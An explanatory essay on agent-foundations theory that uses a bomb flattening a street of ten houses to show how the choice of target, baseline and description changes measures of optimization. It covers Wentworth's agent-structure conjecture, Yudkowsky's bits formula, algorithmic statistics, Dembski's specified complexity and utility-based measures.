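# Does an explosion hit a small target? How the choice of baseline and description decides the answer

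## How a bomb became a test case for steering

Agent foundations is the branch of AI alignment research that studies, mostly with mathematics, what goal-directed systems are and how to recognize them. Its researchers use *optimization*, or *steering*, to mean a process that moves the world into a set of outcomes that would otherwise have been unlikely. The smaller the set, the stronger the optimization. Someone who tidies a room steers it, because few of the possible arrangements of its contents are tidy. Explosions are harder to classify because they change their surroundings thoroughly and very reliably, but leave behind disorder, which can take a great many forms. An explosion can therefore count as very strong optimization or almost none, depending on how one measures the set of outcomes it leads to.

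### The conjecture

Explosions entered this literature as a possible counterexample to a conjecture about agents. The web page *Agent structure problem* traces the idea within agent foundations to a 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant, who asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth made the question more precise in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). He conjectures that a system very probably contains a world model and a search process if it robustly steers things far away from it into a relatively small part of their state space, the set of all conditions they could be in. He also conjectures that this probability approaches 1 as the system's size or optimization power grows.

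Wentworth uses most of these words in a special sense. He pictures the world as a large network of variables, with the system as one cluster inside it. A part of the world is far away if the system can affect it only through many layers of other variables. A world model is a component that takes in observations and answers queries from the rest of the system. A search process is a component that accepts a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. Listing and checking every possible action, which Wentworth calls brute-force search, is a special case. World models and search processes must both exist inside the system, so a proof that the system merely behaves as if it had a model would earn no credit under Wentworth's rules.

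If something like this were true, people could infer something about an AI system's internal structure by watching what it does to the world. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a post from April 2024, describes the hoped-for theorem as a way to calculate the minimum amount of agent structure a model must have from its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it performed.

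A few months before Wentworth's post appeared, Thomas Kwa offered a $5,000 bounty on the problem. Kwa would pay whoever stated the theorem precisely and proved it before Wentworth did, or disproved it and proved a well-motivated weaker statement. Partial contributions would earn a proportional share, and the bounty would shrink to zero over roughly the next twelve months.

Kwa's wording of the premise lacked the word "robustly", and Thane Ruthenis pointed out the problem this causes in the comments under Wentworth's post. Ruthenis took the case for the conjecture to be that controlling a distant point requires controlling the causal path to it and cancelling outside influences on it, and that both require prediction. The system will also meet new disturbances, so it needs a general way of finding solutions. This argument doesn't apply to a sheltered target, which a few simple rules can control.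 A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without modelling anything. The argument would apply to a thermostat that could hold that temperature while a hostile civilization tried to cool the room. Wentworth replied that robustness had always been part of the intended problem, and added the word to the post.

The conjecture has stayed informal. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* says that its subject is not yet a conjecture in the mathematical sense, because nobody had defined the objects it is about. There are related theorems, however. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to generalize to multi-step, goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* shows that agents acting under uncertainty need world models and a memory that works like a set of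 beliefs to perform well across tasks, without assuming that they act optimally. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) measures how much information about the world one can extract from an optimal policy for a particular goal, and makes no claim about the form an internal model takes. All of these results start with a goal or task and establish what an agent needs to do well at it. Wentworth's premise supplies no goal, so somebody has to look at what a system did and judge whether the result was a small enough chunk of the possibilities, which is difficult in the case of the bomb.

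### The exchange of 2022

In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, asked whether one could disprove the claim with a single system that steers distant parts of the world into a small part of their state space, with no world model or planning. Wentworth answered that one could in principle, but that a supposed counterexample might well show only that the problem description had left something out. For instance, if it worked only under very specific conditions, one could exclude it because such things rarely arise spontaneously in a large system. A real disproof, he said, would have to argue that nothing basically like the claim is true. He did see one merit in a physical counterexample, since it could not be an accident of some particular mathematical framework.

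The post sets the same uneven standard. A proof may use any framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a disproof has to cover all such frameworks. That is reasonable for a claim nobody has made precise, but it limits what the bomb example can show. The thermostat had already exposed a gap in the premise, and adding a word fixed it. If the bomb satisfies the amended premise, the likely response is to add another condition, and the interesting question is what that condition would be.

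Flint then listed four cases, warning that they were naive and did not really rule out the conjecture. Three were a pathogen that steers a whole human population into coughing, a computer that waits 24 hours and then takes over other machines through a security flaw its owner had discovered, and an animal species that spreads out and remakes the places it colonizes. The first on his list was a nuclear bomb, which steers many far-away objects into a high-entropy configuration and "does so very robustly". (Entropy roughly measures how many detailed arrangements fit a coarse description.) Flint immediately doubted this example, because a high-entropy configuration may not be a small part of the state space.

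Eigil Rischel thought "perhaps" was too weak, because "high entropy" basically means being a large part of the state space. If so, the bomb never satisfied the premise, and its lack of a world model is not a counterexample. Adam Jermyn objected on different grounds, that a bomb works by brute force and does the same thing whatever its surroundings are.

Flint had also attacked the conjecture's conclusion. He argued that for any agent that first models the world and then plans, one can write a program that combines the two steps. The program samples many world models, scores each one, and adjusts its plan slightly in proportion to each score. Given enough computation, it should arrive at the same plan without ever storing an overall picture of the world. That argument concerns what should count as having a model. The bomb obviously has no model, and neither Flint nor Rischel questioned that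 it acts reliably at a distance, so the only condition left to dispute is that the target be "relatively small".

In the same discussion, a commenter called Shmi proposed a black hole as something that literally steers distant matter into a small chunk of its state space and is mostly vacuum inside. In standard physics, a black hole has far more entropy than the matter that collapsed to form it. Its contents are confined to a small region of space but have far more possible arrangements, so Rischel's reply would apply here too. People who find the black hole a more convincing example than the bomb are probably judging smallness by physical size rather than by the number of possible arrangements.

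### What "large" and "small" leave open

Rischel uses the word "entropy" correctly. It measures the size of a set of arrangements, and the ruins of a city can lie in vastly more arrangements than the standing city can. But the conjecture's phrase "relatively small" has no stated baseline. One could equally well ask how likely the city was to be in this condition today if no bomb had gone off. Nearly every city standing in the morning is still standing that evening, so by that test a flattened city is rare, and whatever reliably produces one has hit a small target.

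A pack of 52 playing cards can be used to define the terms. A *microstate* is a complete description of a system, down to every particle. If we treat the cards as indivisible, a microstate of the pack is the exact order of its cards, of which there are 52!, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷. A *macrovariable* is a coarse feature, such as the number of red cards in the top half. A *macrostate* is the set of all microstates that share the same values of the chosen macrovariables. "All 26 reds on top" is a macrostate with 26! × 26! members, about 1.6 × 10⁵³, because the reds can be in any order among themselves and so can the blacks. *Coarse-graining* is the choice of macrovariables. Looking only at colours groups the orders differently from looking only at the positions of the aces.

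The *entropy* of a macrostate is the logarithm of the number of its microstates. With logarithms to base 2, "all reds on top" has an entropy of about 177 bits, and the well-mixed macrostate with 13 reds in each half has about 223. The difference of about 47 bits means that roughly a hundred trillion times as many orders are well mixed. A *bit* stands for one halving, so an event with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and drawing a spade, with probability 1/4, carries two. The entropy of a probability distribution is the average surprise, so a fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a two-headed coin has none.

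These definitions count arrangements but don't specify what would normally have happened. A *baseline* is the default probability distribution over outcomes that somebody uses to judge how unlikely an outcome is. One baseline for the pack makes all orders equally likely, as after a long shuffle. Another describes the packs in a shop, almost all of which are still in factory order. The *target region* is the set of outcomes that count as a hit. If you must cut a queen or better to win, with aces high, your target region is 12 cards out of 52. The *bits of optimization* in a result are minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the baseline assigns to the target region.

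Suppose you want to measure how small a target was hit by shuffling a pack of cards, and the target is "out of factory order". If all orders are equally likely, every order but one qualifies, so the score is practically zero bits. If the baseline is instead the packs in a shop, where one in 1,024 has been unwrapped and shuffled, the same pack with the same target scores ten bits. If all orders are equally likely but you look at the shuffled pack and make its exact order the target, the score is almost 226 bits, as it would have been for any other order.

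As with the shuffled pack, how unlikely a flattened city is depends on the baseline. Rischel counts arrangements, which amounts to treating them all as equally likely. People who think ruins are rare take their probabilities from the world as they find it, as the shopkeeper does. Neither view is mistaken about entropy or bombs.

Flint and Rischel ran into the same difficulty over the computer with the security flaw. Rischel wanted to exclude it on grounds of probability, because the vast majority of a computer's possible initial states contain no such exploit and no script to launch it, so one has to bring in the programmer, who does have a world model. Flint answered that the vast majority of initial states for a lump of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen atoms contain no programmer either, and that a single exploit is more likely to form from nothing than a human being because it is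 much simpler. Both called something improbable without an agreed distribution to take the probabilities from.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* nearly supplies the missing specification in its informal account of agent behaviour. An agent-like thing makes the world go some other way than the "default" one, and the more specific the target it seems to hit, the more agentic its behaviour. This account includes a target and a baseline, but it leaves implicit the description of the world, which determines what can count as specific.

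Deciding whether the bomb hit a small target requires a target, a baseline and a description. The target could be a city destroyed at least as badly as this one, or this exact field of debris. The baseline could be an ordinary day in the city, or every arrangement of its matter, weighted equally. The description could record only which buildings are standing, or the position of each brick. Flint's example and Rischel's reply specify none of the three.

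## How the bits are counted, and who picks the target

Most attempts to put a number on steering build on a formula by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he starts from two inputs. One is an ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a measure over those outcomes, which can be a simple count if there are finitely many. You take the outcome that actually happened, add up the measure of every outcome that ranks at least as high, and divide by the measure of the whole space. This gives a fraction, such as one in a million. The fractions soon become unwieldy, since it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Yudkowsky therefore takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal:

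bits of optimization = −log₂ (baseline probability of an outcome at least this good)

The measure is the baseline, which Yudkowsky describes as giving the "unoptimized probabilities". The ordering and the actual outcome together determine the target region.

Alex Altair, an agent foundations researcher, restated the formula in a series of drafts in 2023 and named its result the *absolute optimization* of a state. Suppose a system has eight equally likely states, ranked from 0 (worst) to 7 (best). State 7 scores 3 bits because only one state in eight is that good. State 6 scores 2 bits because a quarter of the states are at least as good, and state 4 scores 1 bit because half are. State 0 scores 0 bits because every state is at least as good. If three coin flips are ranked by the number of heads, three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score 1 bit because half of the eight possible sequences contain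 at least two heads.

Oddly, zero on this scale means the worst possible state. A state in the middle of the ranking scores about one bit, and a state picked at random from the eight averages 1.1 bits even though nobody has optimized anything. Altair was uneasy about this and expected to rely more on *relative optimization*, which is the absolute optimization of a later state minus that of an earlier one. Moving from state 4 to state 6 then scores one bit, moving back scores minus one bit, and staying put scores zero.

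### Ten houses

Suppose a street has ten houses, each either standing or rubble, and one blast leaves all ten as rubble. Suppose also that each house has 2¹⁰ microstates in which it is standing and 2³⁰ in which it is rubble, though the real numbers would be enormously larger. Under the baseline used here, each house is equally likely to be standing or rubble, independently of the others, and the probability of each condition is spread evenly over its microstates. This baseline makes the arithmetic easy, but others give very different scores.

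If you rank the outcomes by how many houses are in ruins, the blast scores 10 bits, because it produced the best of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely combinations. A weaker blast that left two houses standing would score only 4.2 bits, because 56 of the combinations have at least eight houses down. If you rank the outcomes by how many houses are still standing, the flattened street is the worst outcome and scores zero. Relative to an intact street, the flattened street therefore scores plus 10 bits under the first ranking and minus 10 under the second.

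Equal effort can earn very different numbers of bits. Suppose one blast flattens five of the ten houses on a street and a second flattens the other five. With ruins ranked highest, the first blast scores 0.7 bits and the second 9.3, because under the baseline half the street is expected to be in ruins anyway. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the number seemed to depend on the size of the problem space more than anything else. For example, a program that always prints the smallest number it can scores about 33 bits if its printer has room for ten digits and 66 bits if it has room for twenty. Likewise, a bomb large enough to flatten a street of twenty houses would score 20 bits, even though it works the same way.

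Yudkowsky replied to a related comment that he was only adding up a measure over outcomes, not trying to capture how much effort a result takes. That is a fair defence of the formula, but it means that the figure of 10 bits depends on the result, the ordering and the baseline, and would be the same if something other than the bomb had produced that result.

### Naming the target afterwards

The formula accepts any ordering, even one chosen after the explosion. Someone could record the position of every fragment and rank that exact arrangement above all others. Under the baseline, each house has a 1/2 chance of being rubble and, if it is, a 2⁻³⁰ chance of being rubble in that particular arrangement. The probability is therefore 2⁻³¹ per house and 2⁻³¹⁰ for the street's ten houses, so the blast scores 310 bits under this ordering.

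The web page *Defining optimization* lists such "trivial optimization targets" among the difficult cases for any definition. It doesn't treat them as a serious threat, but it says a good definition must deal with them. Altair's unfinished draft *Detecting optimization* (2023) notes that the problem gets worse in continuous systems, where every exact state has probability zero, so whatever happens could score infinitely many bits.

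One remedy is to subtract the number of bits needed to describe the target. Mathematicians have studied this correction for decades as algorithmic statistics. It uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a typical string of a million coin flips has no program much shorter than itself. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), a survey of the field, defines the *randomness deficiency* of an outcome as the negative logarithm of its probability minus its complexity.

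Specifying one of the 2³⁰ possible arrangements of a house's debris takes 30 bits, so specifying the arrangements for all ten houses takes 300. Subtracting 300 from 310 leaves 10 bits, the same as for the plain description "all ten are rubble". The extra 300 bits came from the person who wrote down the fragments' positions.

The correction also works for a more ordinary outcome, in which five houses stand and five are rubble, in no particular order. The exact microstate of this street scores 210 bits against the baseline. Describing it also takes 210 bits: 10 to list which houses stand, 50 for the details of the standing houses and 150 for the details of the ruins. The difference is zero, as it should be for the kind of outcome the baseline predicts. An intact street keeps 10 bits, as a flattened one does, because under this baseline ten standing houses are as unlikely as ten ruins.

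These leftover bits are the outcome's randomness deficiency. *On Algorithmic Statistics for space-bounded algorithms* (2017) explains that when all the outcomes in a set are equally likely, less than a 2^(−β) fraction of them have a deficiency above β. A leftover of 10 bits therefore corresponds to a chance of about one in a thousand. This holds even if you chose the target after seeing the result, because there are too few short descriptions for many outcomes to have one.

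Ten bits is a small margin, though. The description "all ten are rubble" itself takes perhaps two or three bits in a language designed for describing streets, and many more in one that first has to define a house. *Algorithmic statistics* notes that complexity is defined only up to a constant that doesn't grow with the size of the object, and that no program can compute complexity in general. The constant hardly matters when the margin is millions of bits, but a change of language could erase a margin of ten. The correction therefore reliably removes the false 300 bits, but it can't establish that the remaining 10 are real.

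### When it pays to speak of a goal

Yudkowsky had already given an informal version of this reply in 2008. He asked how you know, when 30 coin flips land in some random-looking pattern, that no mind wanted exactly that pattern. *Measuring Optimization Power* answers in terms of message length. Telling somebody what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten their description of future events by more than the length of what you told them. You need some of your evidence to establish that there is an optimizer and to work out its target and power. Only what the theory predicts beyond that evidence counts as a gain.

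He added that there must be no better description that leaves out optimization. If a coin always lands heads, you can just say so, and saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. Talk of goals is useful when you can't predict the intermediate steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

The bomb meets half of this test, because we can predict that the street will be flat without being able to predict where each brick will land. However, we can predict the same thing from "buildings close to a large explosion collapse", which is short and doesn't mention a goal. By Yudkowsky's standard, there is therefore no reason to treat the bomb as an optimizer, regardless of its score, which is still 10 bits.

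A commenter raised a statistical objection that widens this gap. The formula gives the chance of doing *at least* this well without optimization, much like a p-value in a significance test. Judging whether an optimizer was at work requires comparing how probable this particular result is with one and without one. If every plausible optimizer would have scored at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though a result at least that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times.

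Altair's draft makes that comparison explicitly, using 20 heads in a row. A fair coin produces this sequence about once in a million tries, but every other sequence of 20 flips is equally rare. The heads are suspicious because of a rival hypothesis, that the coin always lands heads. Even if only one coin in a thousand were like that, 20 heads would make the odds about a thousand to one in favour of the trick coin. For an irregular sequence, you could also imagine a coin rigged to produce exactly that sequence. But you would have to divide the small probability you give to rigged coins among a million such coins, which cancels the advantage. Altair proposes to weight hypotheses about optimizers in the same way, with more weight on those that a shorter program can express.

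Two arguments suggest that real targets have short descriptions. Altair argues that if an optimizing process represents its ordering inside itself, the ordering must be much smaller than a complete state of the system, because the process is only part of that system. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* (Dingle and Hutter, 2026) argues that, under certain conditions, the extreme solutions of optimization problems are more likely to have low complexity. The flattened street fits this pattern, since it is the extreme of a ranking by ruined houses and is very easy to describe. But the bomb contains no representation of an ordering. So even though we should expect an optimizer's target to have a short description, a short description is poor evidence that an optimizer chose the target.

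Altair didn't finish this part of the work. A follow-up draft, *Inferring minimizers*, sets out to apply the idea to systems that change over time, but it ends after sorting orderings by whether they have a lowest element.

### The quarrel over specified complexity

Under Yudkowsky's post, one reader joked that he had given believers in intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of deliberate design, a new argument, since a universe highly optimized for life would imply an optimizing agent. Yudkowsky's idea does resemble one from that movement. William Dembski, a mathematician and theologian who is one of its best-known advocates, has long promoted a quantity he calls *specified complexity*. *Specified Complexity Made Simple* defines it as minus the base-2 logarithm of an event's probability, less the length in bits of its shortest description. In Dembski's poker example,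 "royal flush" and "single pair" are about equally short descriptions, but only the royal flush is also improbable. A random hand is a royal flush only about once in 650,000 deals and contains a single pair more than 40 percent of the time.

This is the same subtraction that reduced 310 bits to 10. Dembski derives a similar guarantee that all events with at least *n* bits of specified complexity have a combined probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The derivation is sound, but his critics, who were mostly responding to earlier and looser versions of his argument, objected to the probabilities he used, the targets he chose and the conclusions he drew.

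In *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"* (2009), Elsberry and Shallit found that Dembski switched between baselines. One of his examples was a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that turns random characters into a 28-character line from *Hamlet* through repeated mutation and selection. If all strings of that length are equally likely, the line scores about 133 bits. If the baseline is what the program does, the line is certain to appear and scores zero. Dembski used both calculations in the same book. Likewise, a bomb that reliably flattens streets scores zero against a baseline that already includes the bomb.

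The statistician Olle Häggström made a more technical objection to the uniform baseline. Dembski had relied on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method beats blind guessing when you average over all possible problems. Häggström explained in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007) that averaging over all problems amounts to assuming that each DNA sequence's fitness is a separate random draw, unrelated to the fitness of similar sequences. Nobody who knows biology believes this. *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?* compares the assumption with a uniform distribution over all possible images, under which a picture will almost certainly look plain grey. The street's baseline has a milder form of the same fault, because it treats the fate of each house as a separate coin toss and so ignores events that destroy several houses at once.

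Elsberry and Shallit also accused Dembski of deriving his targets from the result. He had compared a legitimate target to one painted on a wall before the archer shoots, and required a pattern that someone could identify without looking at the event. One of his examples was a string of 1,000 binary digits that was supposed to encode the prime numbers up to 89, with filler at the end. Elsberry and Shallit found that the string he printed left out 59, so nobody could have identified it in advance from knowing the primes. They also pointed out that you can easily add a clause to the target for each new observation and claim that the pattern still fits. Dembski's current definition answers much of this complaint because it penalizes a description for its length in bits, and each added clause makes the description longer.

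Counting the bits doesn't settle what a high score means. Elsberry and Shallit used Kolmogorov complexity to reject chance in the case of Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey official who was supposed to assign ballot positions fairly and put his own party first in 40 of 41 elections. Assuming for argument's sake that this record has a description of at most 10 bits, they put the probability of a fair coin producing any record that simple at about one in a billion. But they took this to reject only the fair-coin hypothesis, leaving every other explanation to be judged on its merits. Nature produces many simple and seemingly improbable patterns. Their examples include ice crystals and fairy rings, circles of fungus up to 200 metres across that form because the fungus grows outward at the same rate in all directions.

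A blast also spreads outward and leaves a simple pattern. Its 10 bits are good evidence against the hypothesis that a separate coin toss decided whether each house fell, but nobody had proposed that hypothesis. The bits don't favour an agent over any other common cause.

### From orderings to utilities

Even with an agreed target and baseline, an ordering can rank a street with one house standing above a street with none, but it doesn't show how much better that is. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that you can't average positions in a ranking, so to measure a process over time you have to pick its best moment, the worst, the median or some other quantile, and that choice is arbitrary.

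A utility function supplies the distances by giving each outcome a number, such that an agent choosing between gambles prefers the one with the higher average, or *expected utility*. In 2023 Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a utility-based measure of optimization as natural as the bit is for information. They showed that Yudkowsky's formula can rank actions in the wrong order for this purpose. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. One action guarantees the middle outcome. Another gives even odds of the best and the worst, for an expected utility of 2. Yudkowsky's bits, averaged over the possible results, come to 0.79 for the gamble and 0.58 for the safe action.

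They then wrote down six requirements for a measure that compares an action's results with a default:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
- Adding the same number to all of them makes no difference.
- The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
- An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
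- If you toss a coin, fair or biased, to choose between two actions, the score is the correspondingly weighted average of their scores.

The second and third requirements are there because the scale and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Although each of the six requirements looks harmless, together they allow only expected utility itself, shifted and rescaled. The averaging requirement means that an action's score is the average of a score attached to each outcome. Those outcome scores are a utility function, and because higher expected utility must always mean a higher score, they rank all gambles exactly as the original utilities do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in scale and zero point. The fourth requirement sets the zero at the default's expected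 utility.

Let utility be the number of ruined houses on the street. The default gives an average of five and the blast gives ten. A measure of the permitted kind could put the improvement at 5, in units of one house, or at 0.5, in units of the whole street. Neither figure is in bits or adds any information to the count of ruined houses. The theorem leaves open how the scale depends on the default and the utilities, so a cleverly chosen scale might still be interesting. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took their result as moderately strong evidence that a useful new measure must give up one of the six requirements.

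Scott Garrabrant, whose question about agent-like behaviour lies behind Wentworth's conjecture, suggested giving up averaging. He starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's preferences. The amount of optimization is then the *least* disturbance that could have achieved an expected utility at least as high as the action's, so any disturbance beyond that doesn't count.

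This proposal measures disturbance with *relative entropy*, also called KL divergence, which gives, in bits, how far one probability distribution differs from another. To find the relative entropy of A from B, you divide the probability A gives each outcome by the probability B gives it, take the base-2 logarithm, and average the results using A's probabilities. Swapping A and B usually changes the answer because it changes which outcomes count most in the average.

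The effect of the swap is large when destruction is nearly certain. Take a single house that by default has an even chance of being rubble, and a blast that flattens it with probability 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, so that it survives one time in 1,024. The relative entropy of the result from the default is about 0.99 bits. It can never exceed one bit, because going from an even chance to certainty removes exactly one bit of uncertainty. Garrabrant's measure takes the relative entropy in the opposite direction, of the default from the result:

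½ log₂ (½ ÷ 1023/1024) + ½ log₂ (½ ÷ 1/1024) ≈ −0.5 + 4.5 = 4.0 bits

Almost all of this score comes from the outcome in which the house survives, which happens half the time under the default but very rarely with the blast. If the blast left the house standing only once in a million times, the score would rise to about 9 bits, and it grows without limit as destruction becomes certain. Garrabrant's measure is therefore higher for more reliable devices, and Wentworth's premise also requires reliability of anything that counts as steering. But the score depends heavily on the probability of a very rare failure, which is difficult to estimate for a real device.

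The word "least" matters once there are several houses. If the blast flattens each of the ten independently with the same reliability, the relative entropy of the default from the result is ten times as large, or about 40 bits. A device that flattens the whole street 511 times out of 512, and otherwise leaves it to the default, ruins the same number of houses on average with a relative entropy of just under 9 bits. Garrabrant's measure therefore gives the blast no more than that if utility is the number of ruined houses. The other 31 bits or so come from flattening the houses independently, which adds nothing to the utility.

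Garrabrant's measure gives zero when an action makes things worse, so MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added a second half for losses. This half takes the least disturbance needed to get from the result back to something as good as the default, and counts it as negative. The extended measure meets all their requirements except averaging. For the single house, the loss uses the relative entropy of the result from the default, which is 0.99 bits. The same blast therefore scores 4.0 bits for someone who wants the house in ruins and minus 0.99 for someone who wants it standing. A more reliable bomb would raise the first number without limit, but the second could never fall below minus one.

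## Five baselines and five verdicts on the same blast

The figure of 10 bits for the street assumes that each house, before the blast, is as likely to be rubble as standing, which nobody would assume about a real street. Yudkowsky's formula works with any probability distribution as the baseline, and different distributions give the same blast anything from almost zero to 200 bits. We can see the baseline's effect by changing it while keeping the target and the description fixed. The target is that all ten houses are rubble. The description records only whether each house is standing or rubble, which gives 1,024 possible patterns.

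### Equal chances for every microstate or every pattern

One baseline comes from physics. Imagine sealing the street so that no matter or energy can enter or leave, and giving every microstate with the street's total energy the same probability. Physicists use this distribution for isolated systems that have had time to settle into equilibrium. With the example's 2³⁰ microstates for a ruined house and 2¹⁰ for a standing one, the probability that a given house is rubble is

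2³⁰ ÷ (2³⁰ + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.999999

This comes to 0.0000014 bits per house and about 0.00001 bits for the street. The figure for a real street would be even closer to zero, because the two counts would be much further apart. Eigil Rischel's reply that a high-entropy target is a large one relies on this equilibrium baseline.

The best argument for this baseline is that it requires no opinion about bombs, builders or what usually happens on streets. Also, under the laws of mechanics, probability that starts out evenly spread over the microstates stays evenly spread as the particles move. Most other distributions change over time, so you would have to say which moment they apply to.

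The main fault of the equilibrium baseline is that no inhabited street is near equilibrium. The distribution describes a sealed street left alone for so long that every house has fallen down. Under this distribution, finding ten houses standing has a surprisal of 200 bits. The bomb scores almost nothing because the houses are already expected to be rubble.

The 10-bit baseline gives equal probability to the 1,024 patterns instead of the microstates. Its advantages are that it favours neither houses nor ruins and that you can calculate it from the description without knowing any physics. But leaving out the physics is also its flaw, because the probabilities come from how somebody listed the possibilities and would be the same whatever the houses were made of.

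### Why "equally likely" is ambiguous

Both baselines apply the *principle of indifference*, under which you give equal probabilities to a set of possibilities if you have no reason to favour any of them. The principle doesn't specify how to divide up the possibilities, so the probability that a house is rubble is 1/2 if you are indifferent between its two conditions, but 0.999999 if you are indifferent between its microstates.

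The score also depends on how the outcomes are divided. Listing only the number of ruined houses, from zero to ten, gives eleven possibilities, and the flattened street scores 3.5 bits. Adding a third possible condition for each house, "hovering a metre above the ground", gives 3¹⁰ patterns and raises the score to 15.8 bits, even though no house ever hovers. A commenter on the work of Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel gave an extreme example, ranking "the laws of physics continue unbroken" above a vast number of ways of breaking them. If all these outcomes count equally, everything that happens scores as highly optimized. The commenter concluded that a measure must account for what would have happened anyway.

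The problem is worse when the possibilities form a continuum, as the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on what "at random" means:

- If you pick both ends of the chord at random, the probability is 1/3. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the third of the circle opposite that corner.
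- If you pick a random distance from the centre and draw the chord at that distance, the probability is 1/2, because the chord has to be less than half a radius from the centre.
- If you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the probability is 1/4. The midpoint has to lie inside a circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

A long chord therefore scores 1.6 bits, 1 bit or 2 bits, and each calculation treats some set of cases as equally likely.

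Some choices are easier to defend than others, despite Bertrand's paradox. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the answer shouldn't change if somebody moves, turns or enlarges the circle, and that only 1/2 passes this test. A similar argument supports the equilibrium baseline, because the laws of motion preserve it, but no such argument supports equal chances for the 1,024 patterns. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* cites this kind of assumption, a uniform distribution over outcomes with unknown probabilities, as its example of an unjustified hack.

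One alternative to indifference is to give more weight to simple possibilities. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) argues against the assumption behind the "no free lunch" theorems that all problems are equally probable. It suggests using a universal distribution instead, which gives more probability to whatever a shorter computer program can produce. Some search methods then do better than others, although the distribution favours no particular class of problems. On the street, if the description "all ten are rubble" takes three bits, such a distribution gives it a probability of roughly 1/8, and the blast scores about 3 bits. However, "all ten are standing" is just as short, so it gets the same probability, even though houses usually stay up.

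### The street without the bomb

You can account for what would have happened anyway by imagining the same street on the same day without the bomb. Suppose each house has a 2⁻²⁰ chance (about one in a million) of collapsing that day, independently of the others. The probability that all ten collapse is (2⁻²⁰)¹⁰ = 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the blast scores 200 bits.

This baseline measures the difference the bomb made, which is probably what most people have in mind when they call a flattened street unusual. It also makes the measure depend less on the observer's ignorance of the device. In the discussion of MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's work, one participant gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If you think the room had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits. Knowing exactly how the robot works doesn't change the score, because the comparison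 is with a room that has no robot in it. To make that comparison without imagining the second room, you can set up the same mess twice and leave the robot out once.

The formula's usual wording leaves it unclear how much to remove. *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2012 post that reopened discussion of Yudkowsky's original, summarizes the measure as how improbable the result would be if "that process were not present". Under this wording, only the bomb is removed. But *Measuring Optimization Power* itself refers to the absence of optimization, and to how surprised you would be if there were no optimization processes around at all. People build and repair houses, so a world without any optimizers would have no standing houses on this site. If "not standing" counts as a hit, the bomb scores 200 bits under the first wording and practically nothing under the second.

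The baseline also needs a time limit. If the bomb goes off today and nobody rebuilds, the street will still be flat in a century. By then, at the same daily rate, each house would have had a 3.4 percent chance of collapsing without the bomb, so the flattened street would score only 49 bits. Over more centuries, the score would fall toward zero. The bomb's effect is the same, but the houses are more likely to have collapsed without it.

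The main fault, however, is that it treats the houses as independent, as the 10-bit baseline also does. An earthquake, a flood or a gas explosion is far more likely to flatten the street than ten unrelated collapses on the same day.

### One cause for ten collapses

Suppose instead that the ten houses on this street collapse only together, from a shared cause, and that the chance of this on a given day is 2⁻²⁰. Each house is as likely to collapse as before, but the probability that all ten are rubble is now 2⁻²⁰ instead of 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the blast scores 20 bits instead of 200. The other 180 bits came entirely from assuming that the houses collapse independently.

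An engineer who inspected every house separately couldn't tell you which score was right, because both baselines give each house the same chance of collapse. A popular rule for such cases is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what you know. Altair recommends it for setting baselines when some information is available. If all you know is each house's chance of collapse, the highest-entropy distribution is the one in which the houses are independent. The rule therefore gives 200 bits, in effect assuming that the houses are unconnected when you don't know whether they are.

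Even slight doubt about independence removes most of those bits. If you give the shared-cause account a 1 percent chance of being right and independence 99 percent, the probability of ten ruins is almost exactly 0.01 × 2⁻²⁰, which gives 26.6 bits. To defend a score above 100 bits, you would have to give the shared-cause account a probability below 2⁻⁸⁰, which is less than one in a trillion trillion. It is hard to imagine evidence about a street that could justify that much confidence.

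The two numbers also differ in whether you could check them by observation. A city with 3,000 similar streets provides about 1.1 million street-days of observation in a year, enough to expect roughly one collapse of a whole street if the daily chance for each street is 2⁻²⁰. Observing a frequency of 2⁻²⁰⁰ would take about 10⁶⁰ street-days, which is impossible. The 200-bit score can only come from multiplying less extreme probabilities together and trusting that the multiplication is valid.

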